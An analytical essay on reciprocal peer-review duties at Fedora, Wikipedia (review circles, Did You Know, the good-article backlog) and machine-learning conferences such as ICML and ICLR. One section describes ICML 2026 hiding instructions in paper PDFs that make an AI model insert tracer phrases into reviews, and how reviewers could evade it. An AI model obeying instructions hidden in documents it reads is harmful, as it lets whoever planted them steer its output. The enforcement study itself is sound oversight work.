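The main difference between Fedora's review swaps and a collusion ring is that Fedora packagers trade reviews, while ring members trade approvals. Packagers can therefore report serious problems in each other's work and still keep their promise, whereas an honest rejection would break the ring's deal.

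An agreement to trade reviews can turn into an agreement to trade approval without anyone saying so. If Maria and Tom swap reviews every month, each may come to expect approval, and an outsider reading their messages would see nothing wrong. Public reviews with specific criteria help because someone else can repeat the checks. Repeating them is harder at a conference, where much of the verdict concerns novelty and importance.

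Openness helps only when the people who rely on the review know about the exchange and can examine the result, and when somebody does examine it. The posts that Xing and Brian collected were public, but their authors were offering scores without the organisers' knowledge.

The number of available places also affects who gets hurt. A conference accepts a limited number of papers, so a favour to one author can cost another a place. Fedora has no such quota, and a careless approval mainly harms the people who use the package. (Where places are limited, reviewers who compete with those they judge may also gain by being too harsh.)

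### Review circles

Wikipedia's good article review circles aim to give every reviewer a review in return without pairing editors up to review each other. The circles are voluntary, whereas the site's "Did you know" section requires many nominators to review something. About four editors with nominations waiting form a group, and each reviews the next member's nomination. For example, Maria reviews Tom's, Tom reviews Ines's, Ines reviews Karl's, and Karl reviews Maria's. At the end, every member has given and received one review, and four nominations have left the backlog.

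The community argues for circles on the grounds that swapped favours lead to quick approvals. This is its reasoning rather than a measured result, but the eBay and Airbnb studies support part of it by showing that people write differently when the person they review can review them in return.

A circle makes retaliation much harder. If Maria fails Tom's article, Tom can't fail hers in return. He could be harsh with Ines, who might then be harsh with Karl, who might be harsh with Maria. If each of them passes the harshness on half the time, it reaches Maria one time in eight, compared with one in two in a direct exchange. This assumes that the reviews happen in the right order.

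Now suppose all four members would rather be lenient. Maria approves Tom's article without checking the sources and saves four hours. The others do the same, and all four articles pass. Nobody had to promise or threaten anything, and nobody has a reason to complain. The circle protects its members from the consequences of offending a partner, but it doesn't make carelessness any riskier.

One conscientious member would make little difference. If Ines checks carefully and the others don't, only Karl's article gets a careful review. A circle whose members work together repeatedly could develop a shared expectation of leniency, as recruitment groups do at conferences. A collusion ring can assign reviews in exactly the same pattern as a Wikipedia circle, and a conference rule against two authors reviewing each other would allow both.

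The lenient circle lacks an outsider who rechecks some of the articles. Wikipedia's reviews are public, so any editor can do this, but the circle doesn't assign anyone to.

No published study appears to have measured whether circles produce more careful reviews than direct swaps or ordinary volunteer reviews. Pass rates alone wouldn't show which reviews were more careful. In a fairer test, experienced editors would recheck the versions that reviewers approved under all three arrangements, without knowing which arrangement each article came from.

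## Reviewing as a condition of nomination: Wikipedia

Wikipedia has two review processes that draw on the same pool of volunteers, but only one requires nominators to review. "Did you know" (DYK), a section of the site's main page, makes experienced nominators review someone else's nomination for each of their own. Reviewing is optional in the good article process, whose editors have repeatedly rejected a similar rule.

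### Two processes on one site

Did You Know (DYK) shows readers surprising facts from articles that are new, much expanded or newly promoted to good article status. An editor nominates an article soon after it becomes eligible and proposes a "hook", a short fact meant to make people want to read the article. After five nominations, the editor must review one other nomination for each new one they make. They can review in advance, because unused reviews don't expire. The reviewer checks the hook and the article's age, length and sourcing. If the reviewer approves, another volunteer checks the nomination before the hook joins the queue for the main page.

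Each good article nomination gets one reviewer, who can be any uninvolved registered editor with enough knowledge, according to Wikipedia's good article nominations page. An article passes if it is well written, verifiable, broad in coverage, neutral, stable and, where possible, illustrated. If it falls short, the reviewer can put it on hold while the nominator makes changes. An article that passes gets a small green icon. Nobody has to confirm the decision, but anyone may ask for a reassessment later. Wikipedia had 44,349 good articles in 2026, according to its good articles page.

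Requiring one review per nomination doesn't produce enough reviews if newcomers are exempt. Suppose DYK receives 100 nominations, 20 of them from newcomers. The requirement produces 80 reviews, and the other 20 nominations depend on volunteers. During backlogs, DYK therefore requires two reviews per nomination from its most frequent nominators. If they make 40 of the 100 nominations, the requirement produces 120 reviews, and the backlog shrinks by 20.

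On Wikipedia's good article nominations talk page, one editor said in 2025 that this doubling of the review requirement regularly helps reduce DYK's backlog. Another found it unfair because reviews they had saved up suddenly counted for half as much.

### The 2014 dispute over "Did you know"

*Did you know?* (The Rambling Man and Crisco 1492, 2014), published in The Signpost, is a debate between two editors about DYK. The Rambling Man, who had worked on the page where people report main-page errors, thought the duty to review had become a direct exchange: "review my article favourably, I'll do the same".

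Nominators could trade favours in this way if they chose whose work to review. The Rambling Man's evidence was that DYK entries kept turning up on the errors page. Mutual favours could explain that, but so could inexperienced reviewers, unclear rules or the rush to replace the hooks three times a day. A more specific sign of favours would be pairs of editors reviewing each other more often than chance would predict. DYK reviews are public, so someone could have counted these pairs, but nobody in the debate did.

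Newyorkbrad, an editor who replied in the comments, presumed the duty was meant to reduce backlogs and increase participation, and said it had certainly done the second. That is plausible, but greater participation doesn't show that the reviews were careful. Newyorkbrad also pointed out that some of these reviewers would be inexperienced, which made a further check before publication sensible. Nobody reported how many errors that check caught, and The Rambling Man complained that some had got past it.

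Two other comments suggest that the number of people looking at each hook matters. A seven-year veteran of DYK recalled that editors spotted problems more often when more people handled each hook, before the process was partly automated. The Rambling Man said standards had improved over the previous month because of extra scrutiny. Both are recollections, and the second comes from someone who had called for that scrutiny.

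The duty doesn't supply all the labour DYK needs. In the 2025 discussion, an editor said DYK's main bottleneck was the stage between approving a nomination and putting it on the main page. If that is right, the duty has produced plenty of first reviews, but the later checks still depend on a smaller group of volunteers.

### The 2023 delisting

Good article review, which does not require nominators to review other articles, has also failed. In 2023, editors agreed to remove good article status in bulk from the work of one prolific author. Wikipedia's *Good article reassessment/February 2023/article talk notice* (2023) describes a drive covering "over 200" articles that might contain copyright and other problems. The working list, Wikipedia's *Good article reassessment/February 2023/Doug Coldwell GA list* (2023), gives the total as 223.

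An editor could save an article from the mass delisting by opening a separate review and vouching for the content of all its sources. At least three articles kept their status after separate reviews, so at most 220 lost it.

The condition for saving an article indicates that the original reviewers had passed articles without adequately comparing the text with its cited sources. A reviewer who reads only the article can judge its prose and structure, but can't tell whether a citation supports the sentence before it or whether the author copied that sentence.

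One editor later counted 269 reviews of this author's nominations between 2020 and 2022. That count can exceed the number of good articles because some nominations fail or are resubmitted. The editor had written some of those reviews, and said the experience led them to raise their standards greatly and so complete fewer reviews.

After the scandal, editors made *spot checks* compulsory. The reviewer now has to compare a sample of the article's citations with their sources. Suppose one citation in ten is bad and the reviewer recognises every bad one they check. A reviewer who checks five citations then has a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of finding at least one bad citation. If the same author nominates five such articles, and each reviewer checks five citations, the chance that at least one reviewer finds a problem is 93%. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing a prolific careless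 author than at certifying any one article, provided that reviewers share what they find.

The instructions don't say how large the sample should be, and reviewers disagree. Some check a couple of sentences, and others check most of the sources. Several editors called spot checks the most tedious part of a review and said they would review more without them. Others replied that checking the sources is the whole point of the process. One longtime editor suspected that the new requirement had reduced reviewing, because the share of listed nominations under review had fallen from about 20% to about 12%. The editor withdrew that explanation after seeing in the archive that the share had dropped below 20% well before the reform.

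The requirement also needs enforcing. In June 2025, editors discussing the shortest good articles came across a review of one about a 2024 cricket tournament. They judged the review obviously AI-generated and found that it came from a sockpuppet, an extra account used deceptively. The article went back into the queue about two weeks later. The review must have come after the spot-check reform, and the reviewer had no duty to review anything. It is a single case, but it shows that volunteers can rubber-stamp too, and that the process had no routine audit to catch it.

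Editors also wanted more frequent backlog drives, month-long campaigns to review as many nominations as possible. In 2023 they almost unanimously rejected requiring nominators to review other nominations, and another proposal to require this failed in 2024.

### The backlog in 2025

The question came up again in June 2025, when the page listed almost 900 nominations and about 800 of them had no reviewer. Participants in the talk-page debate compiled most of the available figures. Editors had made 3,130 nominations in the year to May 2025, or about 260 a month, so the backlog equaled about three months of new nominations. Some articles had waited almost a year, while others on popular subjects found a reviewer within days.

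The number of people reviewing each month had grown over the previous seven or eight years at about the same pace as the backlog, so a decline in reviewers doesn't explain the backlog.

For years, backlog drives made up much of the difference. The Signpost's *Revitalizing good articles* (2020) reported that unreviewed nominations reached a record 715 in March 2020, so many that the page exceeded its maximum size and stopped displaying some of them. A drive then cut the number to 232. An editor's list of later drives shows weaker results from 2024 onwards, when there were three a year:

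| Drive | Unreviewed at start | Unreviewed at end |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 552 | 285 |
| March 2021 | 579 | 273 |
| July 2021 | 464 | 265 |
| January 2022 | 462 | 165 |
| June 2022 | 520 | 366 |
| August 2023 | 638 | 198 |
| March 2024 | 655 | 399 |
| July 2024 | about 686 | 615 |
| October 2024 | about 673 | 582 |
| January 2025 | 653 | 468 |
| May 2025 | about 830 | 853 |

The drives had different aims, which makes them hard to compare. The one in May 2025, for example, tried to attract new reviewers.

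The figures do show how much the process had come to depend on drives. Editors made 1,501 nominations in the six months between the August 2023 and March 2024 drives, and the backlog rose by 457. About 1,040 nominations therefore left the queue, or 174 a month, which is 70% of those that arrived. During the March drive, about 590 left it in a single month. (These totals include any nominations that people withdrew.)

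The WikiCup, an annual editing contest that awards points for good articles and for reviews, had also helped. From 2020 to 2024, contestants completed between 148 and 336 more reviews a year than they produced good articles. In roughly the first half of 2025, the surplus was only 21. The earlier surpluses may overstate how much the contest helped. The editor who counted the 269 reviews suggested that the author's nominations, which received more than 140 reviews in 2020, had inflated that year's total, and reviews are counted even if they miss copied text.

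### The case for and against a duty

Supporters of a duty to review mostly argued from fairness. A nomination takes up several hours of a stranger's time, they said, so anyone who makes one should give some time back. Nomination and review counts gave this argument some support. The ten editors with the most open nominations had 171 between them. Three of those editors had at least 200 more good articles than reviews, and one of the three had never completed a review.

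Opponents disputed how contributions were counted. A nominator also works during a review, answering questions and fixing problems, so both people give their time to the article. A ratio of reviews to good articles also leaves out other contributions, such as taking photographs and correcting other people's prose. Lifetime ratios can also mislead about current behaviour, since at least one editor with a deficit of hundreds of reviews had reviewed more than they nominated so far that year. Most supporters accepted that a duty to review should apply only to future nominations, because counting past ones would bar some prolific writers from nominating for years.

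Nominators do real work, but it doesn't shorten the queue. Every completed nomination requires one review, so if some people review less than they nominate, others have to review more. The fairness argument is therefore strongest against people who nominate in bulk and never review, and weaker against someone who nominates one article a year.

One supporter of requiring heavy nominators to review estimated that applying the rule to people with at least 25 good articles would produce about 150 extra reviews from some 40 editors, enough for a little under a fifth of the nominations waiting. Another editor calculated that a requirement starting after five nominations in 2025 would affect about 35 people and cover a third of that year's shortfall. Neither estimate accounts for people who would respond by nominating less.

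The opponents' second worry was that a reviewing requirement would discourage nominations. Several editors said they might stop nominating if they had to review, and some found reviewing confrontational or thought they were bad at it. Supporters answered that the backlog was already driving people away, and a few said they had stopped nominating articles because of it. These accounts all come from people arguing for a particular outcome, and stated intentions are a poor guide to what people would do.

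One participant used five years of monthly data to test the supporters' version of the claim, that a long backlog discourages nominations. If it does, nominations should rise after a successful drive. They fell from 262 in July 2023 to 196 in September, after the drive that cut the backlog by more than two-thirds, but rose from 220 in the month before the January 2022 drive to 241 after it. The data showed no clear effect in either direction, though they couldn't rule out a slow one.

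The only evidence on the opponents' view that required reviewing would drive nominators away came from Did You Know (DYK), which strictly requires reviews and still struggles with too many nominations. A requirement evidently doesn't have to drive nominators away. But DYK offers a place on the main page and asks for a shorter review, so good article nominators might be less willing to accept the requirement.

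Some supporters didn't mind if a duty to review reduced nominations, because people could still write good articles without asking anyone to review them. An opponent replied that this would only hide the backlog in lists of finished articles that nobody had nominated. They partly disagreed about whether the goal was to shorten the queue or to improve more articles. If a duty halved both nominations and reviews, fewer nominations would be waiting for review, but fewer articles would be improved.

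The most serious objection was that people who don't want to review would do it poorly. David Eppstein, an editor who opposed several of the proposals, said that DYK's review requirement encouraged "cookie-cutter checkbox reviews" and that he would rather wait 50% longer for a thorough one. Another editor admitted that their own reviews would be more cursory if they were required. Supporters replied that poor reviews already existed, that people with dozens of good articles knew the criteria, and that nobody could know how a requirement would affect good article reviews without trying one.

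The objection is worth taking seriously because a duty to review brings in people with less interest in the work. Volunteers choose articles they find interesting, and one reviewer said that spot checks on such articles took no extra time because they read the sources anyway. Letting required reviewers choose their articles would help, but they could then pick the shortest article or a friend's.

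Nobody in the debate had data on this point, but rechecking the citations in versions that first reviewers approved under each process would have provided some.

### Ranking by reviewing record

Editors had already tried a milder incentive, ranking articles on the nominations page by the nominator's ratio of reviews to good articles, which put frequent reviewers nearer the top. They reversed this in March 2024.

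Mike Christie, who runs the bot that maintains the page, had spent a good deal of time looking for an effect, but the data were too noisy for him to tell whether the ranking had made any difference. Another editor argued that the ranking can't have had a large effect, because one would have been visible despite the noise. That is reasonable, but monthly nominations ranged from 185 to 376 over the five years to May 2025, and variation of that size could easily hide a modest improvement.

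One editor said the ranking had encouraged them to review more, mostly by quickly failing nominations that were clearly not ready. This may be useful, since those nominations would otherwise wait months before failing anyway. It also shows that the number of reviews can rise without any increase in the thorough reviews that most nominators are waiting for.

### What happened next

In late June 2025, Mike Christie proposed a compromise. If the page listed more than 825 nominations, it would temporarily hide some nominations by editors who had more than three good articles and fewer than 0.95 reviews per good article. Each editor's oldest nomination would stay visible, and editors could improve their ratio with new reviews.

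Most respondents opposed hiding nominations. Many said they wanted to see every article when choosing what to review, or that doing so would disguise the backlog. Others opposed it because they wanted a full review requirement instead. The vote clearly rejected this rule, but it is weaker evidence of whether respondents would support a different change.

The rule doesn't appear to have taken effect. On 19 March 2026 the nominations page listed 878 nominations, above the proposed limit. The art and architecture section alone still listed 15 unreviewed nominations from one editor, who had 65 reviews and 633 good articles. The newest of those nominations was four days old. Of the 878 nominations, 766 were waiting for a reviewer, slightly fewer than in June 2025 but more than at the record that caused alarm in 2020.

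Voluntary review pledges caught on. Editors began making them on 29 June 2025, and some promised more than one review for each they received. By mid-July, 14 editors had made pledges, the scheme had produced reviews of 56 articles, and the longest current wait was five days. Review circles had produced about 160 reviews over the previous year. The pledge page's only rule forbade horse trading, and a public tracker showed who had kept their pledges.

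These early results are promising for people who want a quick review and are willing to write one. They don't show how many reviews the scheme added, because reviewers may have moved from other nominations to pledged ones. One supporter of compulsory reviewing predicted that pledges would mainly attract people who already reviewed. The scheme was still running in 2026, and there was still a backlog.

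### Approval without reciprocity

Several Wikipedia language editions also require approval for some ordinary edits, without asking the contributor to review anything in return. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied this system, called FlaggedRevs, in 17 large editions in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*. When someone without an account or with little experience edits an article, readers usually see the last approved version until a trusted editor approves the change. Contributors with accounts become trusted automatically once they pass thresholds that each edition sets.

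The researchers expected the system to block bad edits and make contributors more careful. They also expected it to discourage people, because newcomers would have to wait for their work to be published and experienced editors would have to spend time approving it. They compared activity and quality before and after each edition introduced the system, and separately modelled individual users' behaviour.

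FlaggedRevs was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from public view. There was some evidence that it discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. Tran and colleagues conclude that fears of major harm to productivity may be overstated. These findings are associations over time, because the editions chose whether to adopt the system and something else may have changed in the same period.

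The study shows that a volunteer community can check work before publication without requiring contributors to review in return. It also gives some reason to doubt confident predictions that a new requirement will drive people away, though waiting for approval is a smaller burden than spending hours on someone else's article. The checks also differ, since a trusted editor can often recognise vandalism at a glance, while finding the copied text in the 2023 case required opening the sources.

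## Reviewing as a condition of submission: machine-learning conferences

Wikipedia's good article editors could vote down a review duty because the immediate effect was a longer queue, but a conference has to decide on every paper by a fixed date. When submissions outgrow its pool of reviewers, it must recruit more reviewers, give each paper less attention, or turn papers away. Large machine-learning conferences have done all three, and now get many of their reviewers by requiring authors to review.

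### Why conferences made reviewing compulsory

ICML received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to Kim and colleagues. Su and Su point out in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. They add that unreliable scores can encourage authors to submit borderline papers and hope for lucky reviewers. For example, a weak paper with a one-in-five chance at each conference has a 67% chance of getting in somewhere within five attempts. If each conference gives it four reviews, it will use about 13 on average by the time it is accepted or has been rejected five times.

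AI has also made papers much easier to write. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, warns that people can now generate something that looks like a paper without being able to verify its main claims. An editor at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR) tested this on a small scale by inviting authors to discuss ten submissions that were headed for rejection. Most couldn't answer basic or technical questions about their work, according to TMLR. The editor chose papers that already looked bad, so this is weak evidence about submissions in general.

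*Governance Outruns Analysis* (Xing and Brian, 2026) compares two consecutive ICLR conferences. Submissions rose by 70%, from 11,672 to 19,814, while reviews rose by 62%, so the average number of reviews per paper fell from 4.0 to 3.8.

Requiring one reviewer per paper did not always produce enough reviewers. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language-processing conferences, adopted this rule in April 2024. A year later it was still short of reviewers, according to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*. Some big labs had named the same senior author as the reviewer for every paper they submitted. In the May 2025 cycle, ACL Rolling Review required every eligible author to be available to review, except those with serious reasons such as parental leave.

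### The duty at ICML 2026

ICML's organisers justify the duty to review in the same way as its supporters on Wikipedia did. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that authors should give something back for the reviews they receive.

ICML's call for papers sets two reviewing requirements. Each paper must name a qualified author who will review, and one person can cover at most two papers. Separately, anyone with four or more papers must review. A paper is exempt from the first requirement if it has no qualified author, or if all its qualified authors already cover two papers each or help to run the conference. To qualify, a reviewer needs at least two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author and about as much research experience as a second-year graduate student. ICML aimed for five or six papers per reviewer and did not allow reduced loads.

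If every named reviewer covered two papers, the first part would not supply enough reviews. Main-track papers received 3.8 reviews each on average, so two papers would use between seven and eight, while their named reviewer would write five or six. Authors required to review under the second part, and people the organisers invite, have to make up the difference.

If an author neglects their reviewing, the conference may reject every paper they submitted, whatever its merit. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* counts missed deadlines, low-quality reviews and breaches of the rules on AI as neglect. In the inequality b + aF > c, this penalty makes F, the loss from being caught, very large for anyone with several papers under review.

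It has much less effect on a, the chance of being caught. ICML asks area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, to rate their reviewers. With 1,728 area chairs and more than 90,000 reviews, each had over 50 reviews to read on average. An area chair will notice a missing or two-line review, but has little time to find out whether the reviewer who wrote a long one checked the proofs.

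The conference also has to stop the duty from turning into a direct exchange. It assigns the papers and keeps authors and reviewers anonymous to each other, so that authors can't repay or punish their reviewers. This anonymity failed at ICLR 2026 when someone extracted and released the identities of authors and reviewers for many submissions during the discussion period. ICLR (2026) immediately began receiving reports of attempted collusion, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressure to change their scores.

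### How ICML caught reviewers using AI

ICML 2026 had two rules on using language models in reviewing. The conservative rule banned them. The permissive rule let reviewers use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. Authors could insist on the ban, and reviewers stated which rule they preferred. Every reviewer under the ban had either chosen it or said that either rule was fine.

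*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They hid an instruction in each PDF that people wouldn't normally see but that would direct an AI model to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion. They then searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand. They estimated the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000.

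The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Of these, 398 were the named reviewers for papers still under consideration, and the conference rejected the 497 papers that had named them. It deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. Some area chairs had to find replacements, so enforcing the rule took more of the reviewing time the conference was already short of.

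The test could miss reviews written with a model. A reviewer could find and remove the hidden instruction, or rewrite the model's text, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. In trials before the deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Agarwal and colleagues say the test may have caught only some of the most careless uses, where a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review.

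### The randomized experiment

The organisers also tested whether the rule affected review outcomes. Authors had allowed the permissive rule for 16,877 main-track papers. Kim and colleagues, who worked with the organisers, report that the conference randomly reassigned a tenth of these papers to the ban and compared them with the rest.

The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved to the ban and 26.5% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive rule, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher.

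This comparison understates any effect of the permissive rule, because some reviewers of the permissive papers were themselves under the ban. A second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning one of the rules to each of about 1,900 reviewers who had accepted either. On the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.002 points. The permissive reviewers again wrote slightly more, by about 200 characters, but area chairs rated the two groups' reviews equally.

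Many reviewers ignored their instructions, but not all did, so noncompliance may not fully explain why nothing changed. The researchers ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program designed to detect AI-generated text. It classified 48% of the reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, compared with 35% from those assigned to the permissive rule.

The experiment is good evidence that the permissive rule did not make reviewers more lenient or more severe on average, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. If AI use led reviewers to miss fatal errors in some papers and invent faults in an equal number of others, the conference would accept more bad papers and fewer good ones, while the acceptance rate and average score stayed the same. The researchers did not plant errors to test whether reviewers caught them. They measured quality by area chairs' ratings,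 which can be higher for longer reviews. They acknowledge that AI-assisted reviews may look better without being more accurate or useful.

### How many breaches went undetected

After the review process ended, Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously. Of the 732 who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a language model. Of the 425 who said they had been under the permissive rule, 36.5% admitted at least one use the rule explicitly prohibited, such as asking for criticisms or drafting part of the review.

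ICML caught 506 of the roughly 11,000 reviewers who worked under the ban, or about 4.6%. This share can be compared with the 22.5% because both are percentages of people. The 1.5% exposed by the hidden phrases is a percentage of reviews, and each reviewer wrote about five, so dividing 22.5 by 1.5 does not show that the test caught one offender in 15.

The survey also excluded everyone the test had caught. If 22.5% of the remaining reviewers used AI, there were about 2,400 users besides the 506 who were caught, so the test caught about 18% of all reviewers who used AI.

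This estimate is rough and probably too high. Only about one reviewer in 14 answered the survey, and winners of the conference's top reviewing award were overrepresented. Adjusting for the award barely changed the result, but it can't correct for rule-breakers who ignored the survey or denied what they had done. The text classifier's results also suggest wider AI use, since it labelled only about half of the sampled reviews under the ban as human-written. If AI did contribute to the other half, the hidden phrases caught about 3% of those reviews. That figure may be too low, because classifiers often mislabel polished human writing as AI text.

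The chance of being caught also depended on how the reviewer used a model. It was substantial for someone who uploaded the PDF and pasted the answer into the review, but almost zero for someone who asked for an explanation of an unfamiliar concept.

Suppose that using AI saves a reviewer two hours on each of five reviews. With an 18% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be worse than losing about 56 hours to outweigh the ten hours saved. Losing a paper that took months to write could easily be worse than that, even if the authors can submit it elsewhere. Many reviewers broke the rule anyway. They may have expected a lower chance of being caught, and those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often mentioned their workload, a lack of time and uncertainty about the limits.

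None of these figures measures how many reviewers were careless. A reviewer could spend four hours working through a paper's proofs, write a careful review, and still break the ban by asking a language model to correct her English. A reviewer could also comply with the ban by reading only the abstract, writing three vague paragraphs himself and recommending acceptance. Agarwal and colleagues say they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews. In the survey, 84% of reviewers who used AI said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, though people tend to describe their own work favorably.

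For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2025) addressed the quality of reviews more directly by announcing penalties for very poor reviews containing false claims, misrepresentations or invented references. Tom could still avoid a penalty by writing nothing specific enough to be false.

### Who owes reviews at ICLR 2027

ICLR 2027 requires anyone with three or more submissions to review at least six papers. Each submission also needs a qualified author who has registered to review at least three. One accepted paper at any of about two dozen conferences and journals is enough to qualify. If a submission has no qualified author, its team doesn't have to review, but nobody may be on more than one such submission, or on more than 20 submissions in total.

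Xing and Brian applied these rules to the previous year's 19,814 submissions. Each paper had received 3.829 reviews and had 5.682 authors on average. If co-authors share the demand for reviews equally, each author creates 3.829/5.682 = 0.674 reviews' worth of demand per paper. Comparing this with what authors owe gives the following figures:

| Papers by one author | Demand created | Reviews owed | Owed ÷ demand |
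|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 | 4.45 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 3 | 2.23 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 6 | 2.97 |
| 9 | 6.07 | 6 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 13.48 | 6 | 0.45 |

The first two rows apply only to authors who register as the reviewer for a paper. Their co-authors with one or two papers owe no reviews, and 81% of all authors owe none. The ratio of 4.45 therefore partly reflects one person reviewing for a whole team. A team with one paper owes three reviews and uses 3.8, so it does slightly less than its share.

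A third paper can double an author's reviewing duty, but the fourth through the twentieth add nothing to it. Xing and Brian predict that authors will tend to stop at two papers or submit well over three. They expect totals in the second group to vary widely, because few people can write 20 papers.

As a group, the people with three or more papers nevertheless owe about 24,000 more reviews than they use, because most of them have far fewer than nine papers. They make up 14% of authors. The shortfall comes from the many authors who owe nothing. If everyone did the minimum, the duty would cover 84% of the reviews the papers received, and other reviewers would have to write the remaining reviews, about 12,000.

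### Gift authors and linked penalties

The one-paper limit for teams without a qualified author gives them a reason to add one who did none of the work. Suppose Ines is new to the field and has m papers ready. On her own she can submit one. If she adds a qualified co-author she can submit them all, but keeps only a share s of the credit for each. Adding the co-author gives her more credit in total when

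ms > 1

With three papers ready, it benefits her if she keeps more than a third of the credit, and with 20 the threshold falls to 5%. A qualified author could meet the reviewing requirement for all 20 by writing six reviews.

Xing and Brian prove that a quota can't remove this incentive if it counts a joint paper as less than a solo one. Such a quota changes how much of an author's allowance each submission uses, but adding a qualified co-author still allows submissions that would otherwise be forbidden. A stricter definition of "qualified" wouldn't help either. Counting only earlier ICLR papers would reduce the share of qualified authors from 64% to 45%, but would more than double the number of teams that could gain by adding a gift author.

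ICLR acknowledges that the limit creates an incentive for "gift authorships" and asks people to report them, but considers the limit worthwhile. At ICLR 2026, about 20% of papers had no author among the final reviewers and other committee members. The conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. Xing and Brian found that only 8.7% of papers had no qualified author. The two figures measure different things, because an author can qualify to review without being on the committee.

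The penalties also make an author's losses more variable, because someone with three or more papers who doesn't finish their reviews may lose all their papers. Suppose Karl has ten papers and a 5% chance of failing to finish. If the conference instead imposed an independent 5% risk on each paper, he would lose half a paper on average and almost never more than two or three. Under the linked penalty the average is the same, but he has a 5% chance of losing all ten. For k papers and a failure probability p, linking the penalties raises the variance of the number of papers lost from kp(1 − p) to k²p(1 − p), a tenfold increase in Karl's case.

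Karl's co-authors bear this risk too. They can't see whether he is doing his reviews, and they can't replace him after the submission deadline. Xing and Brian count 899 papers whose only qualified author had at least three papers. The link has some merit because it gives the people with the most submissions the most to lose by neglecting their reviews, but much of the punishment falls on people who had no control over the failure.

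### A proposed repair

Xing and Brian propose three changes:

- Make the duty proportional to the number of papers, at about 0.87 reviews per paper for each qualified author. Someone with one paper would owe about one review, and someone with 20 would owe about 18.
- Let every team submit up to the general limit, so that a qualified co-author brings extra reviewing instead of permission to submit.
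- Replace rejection with a debt that reduces what the author may submit next time.

On the same 19,814 papers, the new schedule would supply exactly as many reviews as the papers received. Qualified authors would owe about 1.3 to 1.5 times the reviewing demand they create, because the 35% of authors who don't qualify would still owe nothing.

A reviewing duty that grows with the number of papers submitted is workable in principle, since ACL Rolling Review has used one. Its *Changes to reviewing workload requirement starting from February cycle* asks that the members of any team whose senior author has more than four submissions together contribute four reviews for each paper. It also limits how many papers any one reviewer is responsible for.

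The repair would have drawbacks. A team could reduce its reviewing duty by leaving a qualified contributor off the paper. Removing the limit on newcomers would also let in some of the papers the limit was meant to keep out, but the calculation assumes that submissions stay the same. A debt against next year's papers would have little effect on someone who doesn't plan to submit any.

The analysis also assumes that everyone writes exactly the reviews they owe, although some people will write extra and others none. It undercounts older authors who qualify, because records from before about 2021 are harder to match.

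Xing and Brian treat their data as coming from before the rule, but in 2026 ICLR already required six reviews from authors with three or more papers. Some authors may therefore have adjusted their submissions, which would make the predicted clustering harder to detect in a comparison of the two years. The scale has also changed. ICLR 2027 received about 60,000 papers, according to a social-media post by Hiemstra (2026), and would need roughly 230,000 reviews at 3.8 per paper.

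### Does compulsion make reviews worse?

Shaochen Zhong, a computer scientist at Rice University, argues in *Position: Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026) that requiring every eligible author to review is a "slow-acting poison". Some authors contributed only a specialised part of a paper and can't judge most machine-learning research. Others have the knowledge but lack the time. Zhong expects that if these authors can't decline, they will do just enough to protect their own papers. AAAI 2026, a general AI conference, told reviewers to "do your best" with papers outside their expertise.

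Zhong also thinks that rejecting reviewers' papers is too blunt a penalty to prevent this. CVPR 2025, a computer-vision conference, rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors included highly irresponsible reviewers. Most of these reviewers had abandoned the job. A conference can prove that a review is missing much more easily than it can prove that someone wrote "needs more experiments" without thinking. Zhong would prefer smaller penalties for smaller failures, within a credit system that also rewards good reviews.

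The 19 papers are a poor guide to how many reviewers were irresponsible. The count leaves out papers by these reviewers that CVPR was going to reject anyway. If CVPR would otherwise have accepted their papers at about the same rate as ICML 2026, roughly 27%, those reviewers had about 70 papers between them. The count also leaves out the papers of reviewers whose careless work nobody noticed.

The main reply is that volunteers alone would not write enough reviews. Zhong concedes that the system would collapse if everyone could opt out freely, and suggests allowing reasonable exemptions while still holding authors responsible for their share. ACL Rolling Review moved in this direction in July 2025, when it began letting people without the relevant expertise ask for an exemption. Its earlier shortage of reviewers supports the reply, since even one reviewer per paper was too few. But the shortage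 shows only that the service needed more reviewers, not how good the extra reviews were.

Zhong argues from incentives, and the paper does not compare reviews by compelled and invited reviewers. The ICML data offer only weak evidence on how the two groups differ. Of the 506 reviewers whom the hidden phrases exposed, 79% were named reviewers for papers under consideration, but this may be close to the named reviewers' share of everyone under the ban. If no paper had been exempt, the two-paper limit would have required at least 12,331 named reviewers, or 69% of the whole pool. Exemptions would lower that minimum, and naming different people for different papers would raise the actual number.

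Kim and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how compulsion affects review quality either, because it randomized the rules on AI and not the duty to review. The labels are also imperfect, since some people who had to review would have volunteered anyway. A better comparison would give compelled and invited reviewers of similar experience the same papers with several planted errors and count how many each group found.

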